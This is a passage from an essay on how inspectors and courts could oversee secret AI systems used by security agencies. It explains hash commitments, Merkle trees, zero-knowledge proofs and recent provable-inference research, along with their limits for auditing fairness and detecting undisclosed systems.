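The Dutch TIB would probably have done no better than the High Court, because it too decides quickly and mainly from what a service tells it. Inspectors from the CTIVD or NSIRA could have found the document authorising the disclosure, as the British inspectors did. But a right to see every record does little good when the important conversation left no record. The power to stop an operation would not have helped either, since nobody was sure of the facts. PCLOB could not have opened an inquiry after January 2025, and an EU supervisor has no authority over AI that a service uses only for national security.

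An inspector might have settled the matter by phoning De Simone. De Simone already knew what MI5 had told him, so the inspector could have asked for his account of the calls without revealing any secret. The chronology that the Commissioner's office published lists repeated requests to MI5 but no approach to De Simone. Perhaps inspectors are so used to keeping secrets from outsiders that they overlook them as possible witnesses.

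Surprise visits could also help, because an agency would have less time to agree on a story or dispose of its notes. After the High Court's ruling, the president of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal called for "unannounced inspections" to test whether public bodies are telling the truth, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s judgment on MI5’s false evidence* (2025). Carr and colleagues recommended a simpler change, that agencies present evidence from the person who knows the facts. A manager who gives evidence instead should name the sources and explain what checks he or she made. Under that rule, the court would have known from the start that the evidence rested entirely on the memory of the officer who made the calls.

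Outside witnesses will be rarer when the secret is an AI system. De Simone knew what MI5 had told him, but a traveller whom a model has flagged usually doesn't know the model exists. However, inspectors can test software, so they need not rely only on what officials remember.

Suppose a service assures inspectors that its model ignores religion. The inspectors could invent 1,000 travel records and copy each one, changing only a detail that suggests the traveller's religion, such as a booking for a pilgrimage. If the model gives the copies higher scores, the assurance is wrong, even if it was sincere. The inspectors could publish that result without publishing the model.

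The test works only if the service gives the inspectors the same model it uses on real travellers. An official could hand over an older or cleaner version, deliberately or by mistake. Inspectors can reduce the risk by arriving unannounced, running the test on the live system and comparing its scores with the logs of earlier decisions. They would still need some way to know that the service had not altered the logs and would not change the model after they left.

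## Cryptographic proofs about secret systems

An inspector who has tested a secret model can use cryptography to check that the agency hasn't altered it by a later visit. A commitment is a published fingerprint that ties the agency to one version of a document without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. An agency could use these two tools to answer some questions about a secret system in public, but not to show that it has registered every system it uses.

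### Fingerprinting a secret register

A hash function is a program that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody has publicly found two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. An agency that publishes a file's fingerprint today therefore cannot pass off a different file as the original next year.

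Suppose an agency keeps four secret register entries. It fingerprints each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, and fingerprints each pair, then repeats the last two steps until one fingerprint remains. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| What the agency fingerprints | Result |
|---|---|
| Entry 1, a face-search program | 8c2e |
| Entry 2, a model that scores lorries | 41ba |
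| Entry 3, a translator for intercepted calls | d907 |
| Entry 4, a watchlist model | 5f3a |
| 8c2e and 41ba, joined | b6d1 |
| d907 and 5f3a, joined | 07ce |
| b6d1 and 07ce, joined | e48f |

The agency publishes only e48f. A year later, a cleared inspector asks about the translator. The agency hands over entry 3 and two further fingerprints, 5f3a and b6d1, and the inspector does three calculations:

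1. Fingerprint entry 3, which gives d907.
2. Join that to 5f3a and fingerprint the pair, which gives 07ce.
3. Join b6d1 to that and fingerprint the pair, which gives e48f.

The result matches the published value, so this is the entry the agency had a year ago. If the agency had since added to the entry a safeguard that did not exist at the time, the first and last results would both be different. The method also works for large registers. With 1,024 entries, the inspector would need only ten further fingerprints.

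The agency should publish the value somewhere it cannot edit, such as an official gazette, so that it cannot show one value to the inspector and another to a court. It can also fingerprint a model or a day's logs, so that an inspector can detect later changes to either. But a fingerprint is only useful if there is a record, so it would not have exposed MI5's false evidence about its calls to the BBC, because MI5 had no notes of those calls.

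### Random padding and dummy entries

Register entries are easy to guess. If there are 50 likely suppliers, 100 products and 100 purposes, a standard form has 500,000 possible versions, and an ordinary computer can fingerprint them all within seconds. The inspector who received 5f3a could fingerprint versions until one matched it, and would then know the contents of entry 4.

To prevent this, the agency adds a long random string to each entry before fingerprinting it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) uses a string of 256 random bits, for which the number of possible values is 78 digits long. Someone who correctly guesses the text of entry 4 still cannot confirm the guess without the string. The agency has to keep the string because it cannot prove what the entry said without it. A law that required such a register would have to treat a lost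 string as a refusal to disclose, or agencies could avoid disclosure by claiming to have lost it.

Padding does not hide how many systems there are. An inspector who needs two further fingerprints to check an entry knows that the register has at most four entries. The agency can hide the number by always filling 1,024 places, most of them with entries that say only "dummy". Every check then takes ten further fingerprints, however many real systems there are.

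If the published value changes only when the agency adds a system, an observer can also tell when it did so. The agency could instead publish a new value on the first of every month, using fresh random strings so that the value changes even if the entries do not.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

In a standard illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind man that two balls have different colours without telling him which is red. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and decides whether to swap them. When he shows them again, she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, with about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red.

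Proofs about computer programs also rely on questions that a dishonest prover could not have prepared for. The prover breaks the program into a long list of simple calculations, commits to the numbers in them, and answers random questions about combinations of those numbers. The method spreads any error so widely that almost every question would expose it, and random masking keeps the answers from revealing anything else. To avoid a live exchange, the prover's computer can derive the questions from the commitments, which it can do only after fixing them. This produces a file that anyone can check later.

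With such a file, the agency could prove that every place in its register contains either a dummy or a system that a lawyer approved before anyone used it. The public would learn that the agency had followed the rule for every system in the register, but not how many systems there were or what they did.

### Proposals for agencies and courts

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed using these tools for automated decisions by governments and companies, such as the American tax authority's selection of people for audit. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) analyses a version in which the authority would first commit to the secret part of its selection rule. For each taxpayer, it would then publish commitments to the person's data and the result, with a proof that applying the rule to those data gives that result. A taxpayer could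 check that the authority had used the rule it committed to beforehand, and had not written a new one to target them, without learning what the rule was.

In the summary of a talk also called *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll presents such proofs as evidence for use in political, legal and social oversight, where people must still decide whether the policy is good. Dutch judges could not verify the government's description of its fraud system SyRI. A proof of this kind might have settled whether the description was accurate, but it would not have shown whether the model singled out poor people.

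According to the 2018 analysis, researchers later found that the design also had a flaw that let any subject falsely accuse the authority of cheating. A tax authority facing hundreds of false accusations could plausibly dismiss the genuine ones too, so the complaints procedure needs as much testing as the proofs.

Also in 2017, Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, considered rules that are themselves classified. Their main example is the American court that meets in secret to authorise foreign intelligence surveillance. If the court ruled that an agency may collect phone records only within two calls of a suspect, it could publish a commitment to the ruling, and the agency could prove that each collection complied. This would help the court as well as the public, because the court has complained that it cannot independently check whether agencies obey its orders.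 But the proofs would be equally valid if the ruling let the agency collect everything, so somebody still has to read the secret rule and judge it.

Frankle and colleagues built and timed much of a system for ordinary criminal investigations. American judges can order technology companies to hand over a suspect's data, and they often seal the order and forbid the company to tell the suspect. Courts then forget many of these orders, so seals that were meant to be temporary become permanent. Under the proposal, each participant posts to a public ledger, a log that people can add to but not edit:

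1. The judge posts a commitment to the order, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police post a commitment to the request they send to the company, with a proof that it matches the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it supplies, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.

The design assumes that judges follow the procedure but may be forgetful, and that police and companies may cheat. In 2016, for example, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this system, the forged orders would not have matched any judge's commitment.

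A proof that points to one order could reveal which judge approved the surveillance and when. The police can instead prove that their request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders, without saying which. On a computer with 16 processor cores, making a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. The proof was 287 bytes, and checking it took at most about a third of a second.

Courts could also publish national totals without telling each other their own figures. In simplified form, a judge who has issued seven orders splits that number into random parts that add up to seven, such as 52, −81 and 36, and sends each part to a different appeals court. Each appeals court adds up the parts it receives from all the judges, and these sums add up to the national total. With 12 appeals courts, nobody can work out a judge's figure unless all 12 collude. In a test with 1,000 simulated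 judges, this took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had exceeded some limit was much slower, taking tens of minutes in the larger tests.

British departments could use the same method to publish the total number of algorithmic tools they have left off the public register, without any department having to reveal its own number, even to the Cabinet Office.

### Proofs about machine learning models

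Proving something about a modern AI model is much harder than matching two court documents, because a single answer can take trillions of calculations. Researchers have recently found several ways to reduce the computation these proofs require.

*FairZK* (2025) calculates limits on how unfairly a model can treat different groups. It uses the model's parameters, which are the numbers the model has learned, and summary figures about the people the model will assess. It then proves these limits without running the model or revealing the parameters. The largest model it tested had 47 million parameters, which is very small for a language model but could be enough for one that scores benefit claims.

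Another approach proves how a model performs in a test. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an auditor chooses what to measure and what result would be acceptable. The developer commits to the model before the auditor reveals the test questions, because a developer who knew them beforehand could train the model to pass. The developer then runs the model and proves the score. The auditor could measure how much the model's errors differ between two groups of people, whether it has memorised a private document, or whether it refuses dangerous requests.

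The inspectors could use this to check whether a watchlist model ignores religion. They could commission a test on 1,000 invented travellers and 1,000 altered copies without obtaining the model. At the speed Liang and colleagues give for a model with 13 billion parameters, 2,000 separate proofs would take about three days on one processor. The proofs could take longer, because Liang and colleagues added up timings of the model's main parts on artificial data and did not time a complete audit.

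A third group of systems proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. This can catch an agency that shows inspectors one model and uses another on real travellers, provided the agency must supply proofs for randomly chosen live decisions. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies, including the point at which the model stopped writing. FlashProve (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026) handles a much larger model, but by default each proof checks only the next token (a word or part of one).

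| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to make the proof | Does the proof hide the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FairZK* | A limit on unfairness | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | A score on the auditor's test | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Yes |
| Solberg | A complete reply | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Anthropic | The next token, by default | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

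These times come from different processors and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but they do show fast progress. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test in which zkLLM, an older system, took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Solberg's proofs are unsuitable for secret models as they stand. Each one leaks a little about the parameters, and roughly 19,000 would reveal them all. A border agency that scored 20,000 travellers a day and published a proof for each could reveal its whole model within a day. FlashProve hides the parameters, and anyone can now use its code, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). But *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that making a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the same text normally.

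Both systems also prove claims about a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's main test, the simplified version's top-ranked next token differed from the original's at about 14% of positions. An agency would have to use the simplified version for its real decisions for the proof to apply to them.

Checking only a random sample of the calculations takes less computation than checking them all. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) used sampling to reach a model with 70 billion parameters, though only in a single run. Song's version works with the original model, but at its default setting a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. A court reviewing a detention should not accept the looser limit,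 though a commercial customer might, since a company that swaps in a cheaper model will usually do so for the whole reply.

The method in this group that needs the least computation uses the tree of fingerprints again. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes fingerprinting the intermediate values of a calculation, which takes about six thousandths of a second, and then opening a few of them for checking. The opened parts include pieces of the model, so an agency could not publish them, but it could show them to a cleared inspector.

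### What the proofs cannot show

If an agency has five systems and fingerprints only four, the calculations will still work, so they won't reveal the omission. Frankle and colleagues accept that no technology can force a log to match what happened. Their design relies on the police and the companies to notice each other's omissions, and it fails if the two collude. In that case, Frankle and colleagues hope that a judge would notice the missing records when the evidence reached court, but intelligence often never reaches a court. For AI bought from a supplier, a law could require the supplier to register each sale separately, but an agency that builds its own software has no supplier to do this.

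A commitment makes an omission easier to prove once somebody has found the system. If an agency claimed that an app like Mobile Fortify had been on its secret register all along, an inspector could ask for the entry and check it against the value published when officers began using the app. The check would fail if the agency had added the entry afterwards.

A proof also cannot show that the data were true. If a model links an innocent man to terrorists through a phone that he sold a month earlier, the agency can still produce a valid proof that it used the approved model on the recorded number and got the recorded score. Song's system likewise does not prove that the information a model gets from outside tools is correct.

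Somebody also has to choose what counts as fair. Suppose a customs model flags 50 people in each of two groups of 1,000 travellers. The agency could truthfully prove that it flags both groups at the same rate. But if the first group contains 40 smugglers, the second contains 10, and the model catches them all, officers will search 10 innocent people in the first group and 40 in the second, so an innocent person in the second group is about four times as likely to be searched. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) objected more broadly that bias often comes from society and not from the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination. Agencies should at least not choose the fairness measure themselves, since they could pick one that their model already passes.

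Publishing a proof can also reveal that a secret system exists. A proof that a police force's face-matching model treats two groups equally confirms that the force has such a model, which is what a "neither confirm nor deny" reply is meant to conceal. Even a commitment can reveal too much. Frankle and colleagues give the example of a judge in a low-crime area, where a single new ledger entry might alert a criminal gang. They suggest letting judges sign as unnamed members of a larger group. Dummy entries can similarly obscure the real ones in a register, but they cannot disguise a detailed proof about one model.

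The agency could give that proof only to a cleared inspector, but an inspector who is allowed to see the model has less need for a proof that hides it. The proof would still have some value, because the inspector's office would not have to store a copy of the model that hackers could steal. Zero-knowledge proofs seem most useful for systems whose existence is public but whose details are secret, such as SyRI or the Home Office's immigration tools. For a system whose existence is secret, a simple commitment is probably more useful.

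### Use by governments

None of this work shows that a government already uses such proofs to account for secret AI. The published tests used random court figures, artificial inputs or openly available models. When MIT CSAIL (2018), the computer science laboratory where Frankle worked, announced the system for courts, the federal judge Stephen Smith called it a "proof of concept" and hoped that court administrators would take up the idea. Anthropic suggests that proofs about AI models could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, which would give governments a reason to take an interest in them.

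Governments could start using commitments long before they are ready for the rest of these techniques. A police force that files entries in the EU's non-public register could publish a single cryptographic fingerprint of all of them every month, at almost no cost. If a court later ordered the force to produce an entry, the judge could use the fingerprint to check whether the entry had been changed since.
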